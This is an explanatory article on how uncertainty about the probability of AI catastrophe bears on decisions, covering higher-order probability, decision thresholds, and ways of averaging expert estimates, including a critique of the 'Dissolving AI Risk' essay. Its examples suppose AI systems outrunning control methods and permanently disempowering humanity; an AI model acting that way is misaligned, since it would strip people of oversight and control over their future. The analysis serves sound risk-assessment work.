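# Does uncertainty about the probability of AI catastrophe matter for decisions?

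## What does it mean to be unsure of the probability of an AI catastrophe?

An AI catastrophe usually means an outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) kills most or all people, or in which people permanently lose control of their future. Its probability is usually called p(doom). Researchers and company heads who state a p(doom) often give a range, and often add that they have little confidence in it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. It also reports an estimate of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who dismisses all such figures, including his own, as "gut feeling". Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to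 Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). Jan Leike, then a leader of safety research at OpenAI, gave one of the widest ranges on record in 2023. An interviewer told him that his own guess was more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike answered that he would probably give the same range (*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, If Anyone Builds It).

A person can be unsure whether an AI catastrophe will happen and also unsure what probability to assign to it. The second kind of doubt is called second-order uncertainty. Whether it should change what anyone does is a separate question from whether it exists. For example, one person is settled on a 10% risk of catastrophe, while another thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. If the second person has to name a single figure, the natural one is the average of the candidate probabilities, each weighted by how likely it is to be right.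 This average, called the expected credence, is also 10% (half of 1% plus half of 19%). The two people differ only in the spread, which is how widely the candidate probabilities scatter around the average.

### Credence, chance and expected utility

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 that it will rain tomorrow thinks a ticket that pays £10 if it rains is worth about £1. Two people with different information can reasonably have different credences.

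A chance, by contrast, is a feature of the world. A radioactive atom has some chance of decaying in the next hour, whatever anyone believes about it. Credence and chance can differ, as in a card game. Once the dealer has shuffled the pack, the top card either is an ace or is not, so the chance that it is an ace is either 1 or 0. A player who has not seen the card should still have a credence of 1 in 13 that it is an ace. When a person knows the chance of an event, their credence should normally match it.

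Credences guide action through expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a catastrophe would destroy 100 units of value and that a safeguard would rule it out but use up 4 units. At a credence of 10% in catastrophe without the safeguard, going without it has an expected utility of −10 and adopting it has an expected utility of −4, so adopting it is better. The calculation requires one probability for each outcome, so a person who can only offer "somewhere between 1% and 19%" must first decide which number to use, and the answer may depend on what the range represents.

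### Five things a range can mean

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe vary partly because they are about different events. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave two figures for the ten years after someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He put the probability that most humans die at 20%, and the probability that humanity has irreversibly damaged its future at 46%. Estimates also differ in what they assume about the human response. In a note to its collection of estimates, If Anyone Builds It objects to any single p(doom) for this reason, since a high figure may come from someone who thinks the world cannot prevent a catastrophe or from someone who thinks it can but won't. A government considering a new law needs to know the probability of catastrophe both with and without the law, because an average of the two would hide the law's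 effect.

Even when the event, the deadline and the policy are fixed, a probability range or a single figure can mean several things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside an AI laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

The range may describe an objective chance that nobody has measured, like the unknown bias of a coin. The bias is a physical fact, people can have credences about it, and tosses give evidence of it. If every bias seems equally likely at first and the coin then lands heads three times in a row, the credence in heads on the next toss should be 80%. There is no comparable series of trials for an AI catastrophe. It could still have an objective chance, as a single atom has a chance of decaying, but physicists can describe the random process in the atom, and nobody has described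 a comparable process that ends in an AI catastrophe. Some philosophers would restrict real chances to quantum events. It is doubtful that one needs them even for a house fire. A buyer who hears that a careless electrician may have done the wiring can use that evidence to revise a credence about fire without supposing that the house has some true chance of burning. This reading therefore makes sense for an event that can happen only once only if one accepts chances for single events, and for AI it is the hardest of the five to defend.

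A person can also divide credence between models of how AI works. In the two-world example, the 1% world might be one in which AI systems improve slowly and fail visibly, so that engineers can correct them in time. The 19% world might be one in which AI systems speed up AI research and outrun the methods for controlling them. Each description is at least roughly true or false, so a person can have an ordinary credence in it. The 1% and 19% are also ordinary credences, since each is how strongly the person would expect a catastrophe if they came to accept that description. None of this requires repeated events, so it works for a one-off event. The practical difficulty is that people may leave out the model that turns out to be true.

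Sometimes a range is a forecast of the speaker's own later opinion. "Between 10% and 90%" can mean "if I studied this for a year, I might end up anywhere in there". This too makes sense for a single event, provided there is something to study. Harford points out that the usual way of testing forecasters, setting a deadline and waiting, is not much use when the forecast is that everyone will die. But he describes a partial substitute, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, starting from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe losses of that size and may learn from them about the larger risk. The later opinions a speaker expects should average out to their current one. Someone who says 10% now but expects careful study to lead, on average, to 30% has no good reason to wait for the study before moving to 30%. Whether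 the study is worth doing depends on the credence's resilience, which is how far it is likely to move as evidence comes in.

The most visible ranges of probabilities come from disagreement among experts. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports a December 2024 survey on extinction or extreme disempowerment in which the median answer was 10%, with 1% at the 25th percentile and 25% at the 75th. In a chart of answers from 2022, the figures run from 0.1% to 100%. These ranges describe a group of people and are meaningful even for a one-off event, but they need not reflect second-order uncertainty in anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2023 that doom was 70% likely and that people who put it below about 20% were "being very unreasonable", which sounds like someone confident in his estimate. Equally, a hundred experts could all say 10% and each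 be deeply unsure of it. An onlooker who wants to base her own uncertainty on the range of expert answers has to judge who knows what and choose among several rival ways of pooling the answers.

Finally, people may give a range because they can't report their own belief precisely. A researcher might say 8% on Monday and 15% on Thursday without having learned anything in between. Hinton's phrase "gut feeling" suggests this kind of noise, and his figures have varied. Besides the 10% to 20% above, he said in 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. That gap could be noise, but he could also have changed his mind, or one figure could be his private judgement and the other an estimate adjusted for the views of people who disagree with him. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, clearly did change his mind. He said in 2023 that his estimate was above 80%, up from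 about 20% two years before. Noise makes sense even for an event that can happen only once, because the speaker is unsure of his own belief, but that also means removing the noise would teach nobody anything about AI.

### The definitive number

In *Uncertainty about Probability* (1988), the decision analyst Ronald Howard proposes a way to describe such ranges that does not depend on objective chances. He treats a probability as a description of someone's state of information. Being uncertain about a probability then means being uncertain about a "definitive number", the number you would assign as the probability if you knew it. In the two-world example, the definitive number is either 1% or 19%. Howard argues that, for a single event, consistency requires a person to use the mean of the possible numbers, which is the expected credence.

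The device covers an unknown chance, a choice between models and a forecast of one's own later opinion, because in each case one could learn something that would settle the probability. It covers expert disagreement only after one has decided what the experts' answers are evidence of. It does not cover noise in one's estimates, because learning that one said 8% on Monday is no reason to adopt 8%.

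Howard's definition doesn't specify how much a person gets to know, and the spread depends on that. Let C be the catastrophe and X the facts that one imagines learning. The definitive number is P(C | X), the probability of C given those facts. Its average over the possible values of X is always P(C), here 10%. If X is only which of the two worlds is actual, the definitive number is 1% or 19%, and its standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 9 percentage points. If X is the entire history of the coming century, the definitive number is 0% or 100%, because that history either contains a catastrophe or doesn't, and the standard deviation rises to 30 points. If X is nothing, the standard deviation is zero. The same person with the same beliefs can truthfully report any of these spreads. A statement such as "10%, but it could be anywhere from 1% to 19%" therefore has a definite meaning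 only if the speaker can say which facts would determine where in that range the probability falls.

### Regress and redundancy

Leonard Savage, whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave expected utility theory much of its modern form, thought that second-order probabilities led to an endless hierarchy. If doubt about a probability calls for a second probability, doubt about the second calls for a third. Savage did find a use for the feeling of being unsure. When a person's opinions contradict each other, he thought, the ones held with less assurance should give way. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (posted online in 2013) turns the objection about hierarchy into a dilemma. If the hierarchy ends in a definite number, one should ask why that number is certain when those below it were not. If it ends in doubt that has no number, the expected utilities come out as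 intervals, just as they would have if one had started with a vague probability. A small error at a higher level of the hierarchy can change a decision as easily as one at a lower level.

The worry has less force when the second level consists of credences about how AI works. Suppose the person in the two-world example doubts the equal weights and thinks the right weight on the 19% world is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. The overall risk is 8.2% with the lower weight and 11.8% with the higher. The average is still 10%, and the two candidates are closer together than 1% and 19% were. The person can stop there, as with any other credence, without claiming that the weights are beyond question. The dilemma does weaken the hope that a second level will be more secure than the first, and adding a second level doesn't give definite weights to someone who has none.

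The philosopher Henry Kyburg made a different complaint, that the extra level is redundant. Kyburg (1987), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, showed that one can always replace higher-order probabilities with the marginals of a joint distribution, which is a single table of ordinary probabilities for combinations of facts. The marginals are the totals at its edges. For the two-world example the table looks like this:

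| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% world | 0.5% | 49.5% | 50% |
| 19% world | 9.5% | 40.5% | 50% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

Every entry in the table is simply a credence in a claim, and the expected credence of 10% is at the bottom of the first column. Kyburg's result holds whether the lower-order probabilities are frequencies in the world or degrees of belief.

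The computer scientist Judea Pearl went further. In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987), he argued that we don't even need to write down a separate distribution over the probability P, because information about the accuracy of P is "a built-in feature of the very same model" that yields P. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) summarizes Pearl's view that higher-order probabilities exist but derive entirely from the original model, as conditional expectations. In the table, dividing the catastrophe entry in each row by the row's total recovers 1% and 19%. Pearl also argued that a probability is open to revision in an interesting way when the event has causes we might learn about. An AI catastrophe, for example, may depend on how fast AI systems improve.

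The philosopher Brian Skyrms defended higher-order probabilities in "Higher Order Degrees of Belief" (1980). He held that a person's degree of belief is a fact about that person, and that people can be unsure of it as they can of any other fact. This account fits noisy introspection well, since the higher-order probability is then about the person's own degree of belief. It conflicts little with Kyburg's view that higher-order probabilities can exist but add nothing to the analysis of uncertainty.

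The spread still matters even though it is redundant. It is contained in the rows of the table, so anyone who keeps only the bottom line loses it. In the coin example, the credence in a fourth head after three heads is 80%. If the fourth toss also lands heads, the credence in a fifth head should rise to 83%, but for a coin with a known 80% bias it should stay at 80%. Someone who remembers only the 80% figure cannot tell whether to raise it after another head.

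### Is 50% the same as half 1% and half 99%?

This problem is more extreme in discussions of AI risk. One person might have a settled credence of 50% in catastrophe, while another gives equal credence to a world with a 1% risk and a world with a 99% risk. Both would accept exactly the same bets on catastrophe, so a sceptic can fairly ask how they differ. The sceptic can ask the same about someone divided equally between 27% and 73%.

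Being unsure of the probability of catastrophe can affect how much good we should expect safety work to do. Suppose the possible probabilities reflect how hard it is to make AI systems safe, and a research programme would halve the odds of catastrophe in every case (the odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not). If the probability is known to be 50%, the programme cuts it to 33%, a reduction of nearly 17 percentage points. If we are split evenly between 27% and 73%, the average reduction is about 13 points. If we are split evenly between 1% and 99%, it is less than 1 point, because at 1% there is little risk to remove and at 99% the problem is too hard for the programme to make much difference.

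The sceptic can reply that this result depends on the assumption about research, and that one could say the programme would lower the probability from 50% to a little over 49% without mentioning probabilities of probabilities. That is correct, and it is what Kyburg and Pearl would lead one to expect. But nobody could have arrived at that figure without knowing that the 1% stood for an easy problem and the 99% for a hard one. If a researcher's answers swing between 1% and 99% from one morning to the next, with no new information, we can't infer from those two figures what the programme would achieve.

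## Why does the uncertainty drop out of a single choice?

Someone who has to act once, and can't find out more first, can replace a set of candidate probabilities with their average without making a worse choice. This is because the value of every option depends only on that average.

### From many probabilities to one

Suppose a person is sure that exactly one of several descriptions of AI is true. She has credence q₁ in the first description and would put the risk of catastrophe at p₁ if she came to accept it. For the second description the figures are q₂ and p₂, and so on. By the law of total probability, her credence in catastrophe is

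P(catastrophe) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃ + …

In the two-world example, with its even split between 1% and 19%, the sum is 10%, as before.

The rule also works for longer lists. In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, Pearl borrows an example from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, in which a man is reluctant to name a probability that a football team will win. His answer depends on whether the league suspends a star player, whether the pitch is dry and whether the players will get a bonus. These three facts can combine in eight ways, and in Pearl's version the probability of a win ranges from 40% to 70% across them. Averaging these probabilities, weighted by how likely each combination is, gives 53%. The man can bet at 53% without knowing which combination will occur.

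Someone might accept the candidates and their weights but act on a higher overall figure, say 15%, to be on the safe side. Kyburg argues in *Higher Order Probabilities* that a cunning bettor could take advantage of anyone whose overall probability differs from the average. Suppose the event is an AI accident that people survive, so the bets can be settled, and that everyone later learns which world is actual. Someone using the 15% figure pays the bettor £15 for a ticket worth £100 if the accident happens. She then sells the bettor two tickets that also pay £100 if the accident happens, each valid in only one world and fully refunded in the other. She charges £1 for the ticket on the 1% world and £19 for the ticket on the 19% world. All three prices are fair by her own figures.

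If the accident happens, she collects £100 and pays out £100, so only the ticket prices matter. She ends up £14 down in the 1% world and £4 up in the 19% world. The bettor then offers her an even-money bet of £9 on the 1% world, which she must also consider fair. She is now £5 down in either world, whether or not the accident happens. Nobody could run this scheme on human extinction, but its only purpose is to show that her 15% conflicts with her own view of the two worlds. If she thinks 15% is right, she should change the candidates or the weights.

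### From one probability to a decision

Take an option whose utility is N if there is no catastrophe and C if there is one. In a world where the probability of catastrophe is p, its expected utility is

(1 − p) × N + p × C = N − p × (N − C)

If N and C are the same in every world, only p varies, so the option's average value across the worlds is N − (average p) × (N − C). A graph of the option's value against the probability of catastrophe is a straight line, and the average of several points on that line lies on the line at the average p, however widely the points are spread.

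In a numerical version of the two-world example, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 units, and a safeguard weaker than the one in the earlier illustration halves the risk in both worlds. Separately, a company is deciding whether to deploy a new AI system without the safeguard. Deployment would bring 12 units of benefit and create a probability p of catastrophe, so its expected value is 12 − 100p, while holding back is worth zero.

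| | 1% world | 19% world | Average of the two worlds | Settled 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the safeguard | 1 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected loss with the safeguard | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Value of the safeguard | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Value of deployment | +11 | −7 | +2 | +2 |

The safeguard is worth up to 5 units and deployment is worth +2, whether the risk is a settled 10% or an even split between 1% and 19%. Deployment's value falls to zero when p, the probability of catastrophe, is 12%. This is the decision threshold, the probability at which the best option changes. Although 1% and 19% fall on opposite sides of it, someone split between them should make the same choice as someone settled on 10%.

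Averaging the probabilities first and then working out the value of deployment gives the same answer as working out its value in each world and then averaging, because the order of the sums makes no difference. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* makes this point about higher-order probabilities in general.

Deployment either goes well, for a gain of 12, or ends in catastrophe, for a net loss of 88. Both people give the first outcome a probability of 90% and the second 10%, so they face the same gamble. Deploying can still seem reckless when half of one's credence is in a world where it is worth −7, but that figure is an expectation over the two outcomes, and nobody will ever experience it. Similarly, in Kyburg's example of a loaded die, someone who bets on a two on the tenth roll wins or loses by how that roll lands. The die's long-run frequency of twos matters to her only as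 evidence about that roll.

For the same reason, ordinary caution about large losses doesn't make the spread relevant. A more cautious person might count a catastrophe as 200 units instead of 100. Her threshold for deployment would fall to 6% and she would hold back, but she would also hold back if the probability were settled at 10%.

Even an extreme spread of possible probabilities makes no difference to a single bet. Pearl imagines a defective machine that makes 49% double-headed coins, 49% double-tailed coins and 2% fair ones. Almost every coin is certain to land one way, but someone betting on a single toss of an unexamined coin should accept the same odds as for a fair coin.

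### What the result assumes

The computer scientist Peter Cheeseman wrote in 1985 that people reach "exactly the same decision" whether they use a single probability or a full distribution over probabilities. Myers accepts this for someone who is certain to take an action exactly once, but argues that it is false in general (*The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities*, 1993). The derivation above makes several assumptions, and each one changes a different part of the calculation if it fails.

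The argument assumes a single exposure to the risk. If a company runs the same unknown risk twice, the chance of getting through both times is (1 − p)². That is 81% for a settled 10% and about 81.8% for the even split, because the average of the squares is larger than the square of the average. Repetition does not always make such a difference. Myers simulated runs of 100 trials that scored +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, with a success rate equally likely to be 25% or 75%. The totals clustered in two groups, one well above zero and one well below, whereas with a known rate of 50% they clustered around zero. The expected total was zero either way, so the spread would matter only to someone whose utility was not proportional to the total.

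It also assumes that the person learns nothing new before choosing. In that case, she averages the value of each option over the worlds and picks the best option. If she will learn which world is actual before choosing, she instead picks the best option in each world and then averages. She would deploy in the 1% world for +11 and hold back in the 19% world for zero, avoiding the −7.

The stakes also have to be the same in every world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the expected loss from an event as its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens. The 100 units can be such an average over milder and more severe catastrophes. But 9.5 of the 10 percentage points of risk come from the 19% world, so the average loss depends almost entirely on how bad a catastrophe would be in that world. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe would be 80 units in the 1% world and 120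 in the 19% world. The simple average of the two losses is still 100, but the expected loss is 11.8 instead of 10, and the value of deployment falls from +2 to +0.2.

Actions also need to have the same proportional effect in every world. The safeguard would be worth 4.75 units if it halved the risk only in the 19% world, but 0.25 if it did so only in the 1% world. A monitoring system that catches visible failures could easily work only in the 1% world, since that is where AI systems fail visibly. Someone who knew only that the risk was 10% and that the safeguard had an even chance of working could not tell whether it was worth 4.75 units or 0.25.

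Finally, the person has to maximize expected utility. Someone who judged deployment by its worst world would use −7 instead of +2 and would not deploy.

### Straight lines and curves

These cases suggest that, in general, uncertainty about a probability can matter when the quantity of interest is nonlinear in that probability, meaning that its graph against the probability is not a straight line. Most of the failures above involve such a quantity. The chance of surviving two exposures has a curved graph. For someone who will learn which world is actual before choosing, the value of deployment falls as the risk rises to 12% and then stays at zero, so its graph has a bend.

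If we replace the safeguard with a research programme that halves the odds of catastrophe instead of its probability, the probability falls from p to p/(2 − p), and the programme is worth 100 × [p − p/(2 − p)] units. For a settled 10%, this is 4.74 units. For the even split, it is 4.50 units, the average of 0.50 in the 1% world and 8.50 in the 19% world, so the uncertainty lowers the programme's value by 0.24 units.

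When a curve is fairly smooth, the gap is roughly half its curvature (how quickly its slope changes) at the average, times the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Here the curvature is about −58 and the variance is 0.09², or 0.0081, so the gap is 0.24 units, matching the direct calculation. With half the spread, the gap would be only about a quarter as large. Even the full gap would affect the choice only if the programme cost between 4.50 and 4.74 units. So when the curve is nonlinear, the spread can change a decision, but in many cases it won't.

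The effect can be much larger when the quantity of interest jumps at some probability. Baron (1987), in *Second-Order Probabilities and Belief Functions*, discusses a legal requirement that the probability of a nuclear accident be below a certain number. If an operator's best guess is under the limit but she can imagine information that would push it over, she can't guarantee that the plant will comply. Suppose a similar law set a limit of 12% for AI systems, and inspectors who later found out which world was actual would fine a company 5 units for exceeding it. A company facing a settled 10% would not be fined. A company facing the even split would have a 50% chance of a fine, which would reduce the value of deployment from +2 to −0.5. The company's payoff here depends on the probability that inspectors will find as well as on whether a catastrophe happens.

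### Is the spread worth describing?

Cox, Brown and Pollock (2008), in *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?*, apply this reasoning to risk assessment. Official guidance is that risk analysts should quantify and display their uncertainties, including those about subjective probabilities, on the grounds that this helps people make better decisions. The paper cites publications on uncertainty from the US National Research Council, the Office of Management and Budget and the Environmental Protection Agency. Cox and his co-authors argue that describing such uncertainties often has no value to the decision maker, and is not worth doing when people must take final action on the information they already have.

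Information can improve a decision only if it might change it. A minister has to decide today, once and for all, whether to allow the deployment in the example. If her advisers say "10%", she allows it. If they say "10%, but it could equally well be 1% or 19%", she should still allow it, so the range doesn't help her. A minister with different values wouldn't need the range either. If she thought the deployment would bring only 8 units of benefit, its value to her would be −2 and she would refuse it, using only the 10% figure.

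Describing the spread can even do harm if it leads people to act on the most alarming figure. According to an appendix to a 2013 US National Academies report, basing decisions on the tail of a distribution instead of its mean will typically misallocate scarce resources. In the example, a government that acted on the 19% figure would pay up to 9.5 units for a safeguard whose expected benefit is 5.

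This argument assumes that the decision maker already has the right average, but the spread can matter for finding it. Baron imagines two equally credible auditors assessing whether a company will go bankrupt. One puts the probability at 90% but hasn't seen the last three quarterly reports, and could imagine changing her mind substantially if she did. The other says 55%, has seen only those three reports, and expects that the earlier ones would change her view only a little. Baron concludes that, other things being equal, someone who hears both should end up closer to the second auditor, who had more information. A listener given only the two percentages would have no reason to favour either. The same applies to a minister with two AI forecasters, even if she has to decide that afternoon. The argument from Cox and his co-authors is therefore stronger for the final figure that reaches a decision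 maker than for the estimates that go into it.

Analyses of AI risk often leave out the weights. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, finds that analysts of catastrophic AI risk typically express uncertainty through narrative discussion or multiple scenarios rather than explicit probabilities. Such analyses are difficult to use for setting risk thresholds or comparing policies. If an analyst describes the 1% world and the 19% world without saying how likely each is, a reader can conclude only that deployment is worth something between −7 and +11. Rough weights would settle the question. Deployment is better as long as the credence in the 19% world is below about 61%, so someone sure only that that credence is between 40% and 60% could still decide.

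An issue brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues instead that decision-makers need alternatives to probability for handling uncertainty about AI risk. It recommends two measures, Belief and Plausibility. Belief reflects the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and Plausibility is one minus the Belief that it will not. For example, if we know only that two of a die's six sides are not stars, the Plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. The gap between the two measures reflects ignorance, and when there is no ignorance, both equal the ordinary probability. The brief suggests that policymakers ask experts how certain they are that a risk will occur and, separately, how certain they are that it will not.

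The answers to these questions could show that an expert's 10% is based on very little evidence, which a minister couldn't tell from the figure alone. But she still wouldn't know what to do. If the Belief in catastrophe is 1% and the Plausibility is 19%, the value of deployment again lies anywhere from −7 to +11, and she needs a further rule to choose. Baron also argues that belief functions, the theory behind these measures, are at best a special case of second-order probabilities. The case for asking about ignorance is much stronger if the minister's decision isn't final. If she can license the system for a year and then review the licence, it helps to know how far the 10% might move in the meantime.

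## Which single number should a spread of estimates be reduced to?

The expected credence is an arithmetic mean. People who summarize estimates of AI risk often give a median or a geometric mean instead, and the choice matters most when the estimates span several orders of magnitude. In one well-known case from 2022, the choice determined whether the estimated risk was about 10% or 1.6%.

### Three averages

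Suppose five forecasters put the probability of catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 12.2%, and nearly all of it comes from the two highest figures. The median, or middle value, is 1%.

To find the geometric mean of odds, we first convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), so that 10% becomes 1/9 and 50% becomes 1. We then multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root, and convert the result o back to a probability with o/(1 + o), which gives 1.0%. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, so the difference between 1% and 0.1% counts for about as much as the difference between 10% and 1%.

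The three averages respond differently when one forecaster changes her mind:

| | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five estimates | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Lowest falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 12.2% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Highest rises from 50% to 90% | 20.2% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The arithmetic mean hardly changes when an optimist lowers their estimate a hundredfold, but it rises a lot when a pessimist raises theirs. The geometric mean changes in both cases, while the median stays the same. The median can therefore be a poor guide to the mean. In the survey that Hanania reports, for example, the median was 10% and the quartiles were 1% and 25%. The arithmetic mean could be anywhere from 9% to 34%, depending mostly on how high the top quarter of answers went.

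### Averaging over worlds

If the estimates describe mutually exclusive worlds, one of which is actual, the law of total probability makes the arithmetic mean the right number to use for betting. In the two-world example, the arithmetic mean is 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 4.6%. Someone who used the geometric mean would charge £4.64 for a ticket that pays £100 if there is a survivable AI accident, although such tickets would cost her £10 each on average. She would also wrongly refuse the safeguard that halves the risk if it cost 4 units, because she would value it at 2.3 units when it is worth 5.

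The median can be off by more. If a person has 60% credence that the risk is 1% and 40% credence that it is some higher number, her median is 1% whether that number is 19% or 99%. The arithmetic mean is 8.2% in the first case and 40.2% in the second.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker, ran a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI. The fund put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas), and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would greatly change its plans. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry by a health economist who posts as Froolow, put the risk from an out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%.

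Froolow started from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had split the path to catastrophe into six steps and multiplied their probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. Carlsmith's first total was about 5% by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%. Froolow adapted the steps to the contest's question and surveyed readers of three online forums where people discuss AI risk. Forty-two people answered, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The steps, with the average answer to each, were:

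| Step, given that AGI exists and the earlier steps hold | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI systems | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity, permanently | 57.0% |
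| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

These averages multiply to 18.7%. When Froolow asked for the overall probability directly, the average answer was 23.2%. Both figures are within the range the Future Fund would have expected.

Froolow got from there to 1.6% with a method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The paradox is that we see no sign of alien civilizations although plausible calculations suggest there should be many. The usual calculation, the Drake equation, multiplies a series of factors such as how many stars have planets and how often life begins on them. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord pointed out that multiplying one best guess for each factor hides how uncertain the factors are. They collected the published estimates, picked one at random for each factor, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The average number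 of civilizations can be high even if a large share of these runs produces none besides ours. For example, if a coin toss decided whether there were ten billion alien civilizations or none, the expected number would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of finding none.

Froolow did the same with the survey. Each synthetic forecast was the product of six answers, one for each step, which could come from different people. Of 5,000 such forecasts, slightly more than half gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The arithmetic mean was about 9.6%, and the 1.6% headline figure is the geometric mean of odds.

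Froolow explained the low result by saying that high and low answers do not cancel out when multiplied. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give a product of 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% cannot raise it. This is why most of the synthetic forecasts are low, but it does not lower their arithmetic mean, because the mean of the products equals the product of the means when the answers to different steps are drawn independently. At a reader's request, Froolow multiplied the arithmetic means of the six steps and got 9.74%, almost exactly the mean of the 5,000 forecasts.

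The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% is therefore misleading. The averages in the table are geometric means of odds, which a few answers very close to 100% can pull up sharply. Using arithmetic means throughout gives an estimate of about 9.7%, whether one ignores the uncertainty about each step or samples from it.

In the Fermi case, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord were uncertain about a number of civilizations and wanted the probability that the number is zero, whereas in the AI case each run already produces a probability of catastrophe. If a fair coin toss decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the probability of catastrophe is 18%, the mean of the two.

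### The two-coin objection

One critic argued against the geometric mean with an example in which a fair coin toss determines which of two biased coins is tossed next. One biased coin lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The probability that the second toss lands heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is about 10%. The geometric mean for tails is also about 10%, so the two probabilities do not add up to 1.

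Froolow replied that he had averaged odds, not probabilities. The geometric mean of the odds gives the correct 50% here, but only because the example is symmetrical. The critic responded with an example that isn't, in which you win only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Suppose you are offered a bet that gains you $80 if you win and loses you $20 if you don't. The bet is worth +$5 at 25% and −$11 at 9%, so using the geometric mean would lead you to turn down a good bet.

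Another reader found a contradiction in Froolow's results. About 7.6% of the synthetic forecasts put the risk above 35%. If the forecasts represent the worlds we might be in, as Froolow proposed, that 7.6% alone contributes at least 2.66 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe (7.6% of 35%), so the total can't be 1.6%.

Froolow accepted that the arithmetic mean was better for the coins. For the survey, he weakly preferred the geometric mean but had no principled reason for it, and he thought the choice of average mattered less than the shape of the distribution. He said any single number would mislead, just as a shop would go wrong by ordering trousers for the average customer, who has slightly fewer than two legs. The comparison doesn't apply to a single choice under risk. The shop's profit isn't a linear function of the number of legs, because trousers with 1.97 legs suit nobody.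 The value of a bet or a safeguard with fixed stakes is a linear function of the probability, so the arithmetic mean is exactly what one needs. Froolow's point better suits decisions that can wait, and he did urge funders to find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

### Are the steps independent?

The synthetic forecasts also mix different people's answers, which makes sense only if a person's answer to one step tells us nothing about their answers to the others. One reader imagined two forecasters, Aida and Bjorn, whom we trust equally. Aida gives 10% for each of the six steps and Bjorn gives 99%. Aida's total is one in a million, and Bjorn's is 94%. Their twelve answers can yield very different results:

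| Procedure | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Multiply each person's answers, then take the arithmetic mean of the totals | 47% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 0.4% |
| Take the arithmetic mean at each step, then multiply | 2.6% |
| Take the geometric mean of odds at each step, then multiply | 21% |
| Mix their answers in all 64 ways, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 0.1% |

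If we think that either Aida or Bjorn understands AI correctly, with equal probability, the combined estimate is 47%. Averaging their estimates for each step gives 54.5%, and raising that to the sixth power gives only 2.6%. The second result is lower because it treats who is right as a separate draw at each step, so in 62 of the 64 possible combinations Aida is right about some steps and Bjorn about others.

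The error arises because 54.5% is the right figure only for the first step. The probability of each later step is conditional on the earlier ones having happened, which is evidence about whom to trust. If the first step happens, which Bjorn thought almost certain and Aida thought unlikely, our credence that Bjorn is right should rise from 50% to 91%. The second step then also has a probability of about 91%, and the third about 98%. Multiplying the six probabilities calculated this way gives 47% again. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026), a mathematical paper on combining experts' models, derives the general result that under arithmetic pooling each expert's weight changes over time according to how well the evidence supports them.

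This matters even if nobody in the survey is as extreme as Aida or Bjorn. Someone who expects AI systems to be hard to align may also expect them to be hard to contain, perhaps because she expects them to be very capable. Froolow acknowledged that his method was very sensitive to correlation. He found more correlation between the survey answers than chance would produce, but most of it involved the question about how hard alignment is. He also tried a version with only four steps, which gave fewer very low-risk worlds but left the geometric mean largely unchanged. Another reader objected that he should have measured the correlations between the logarithms of the probabilities, since the model multiplies them.

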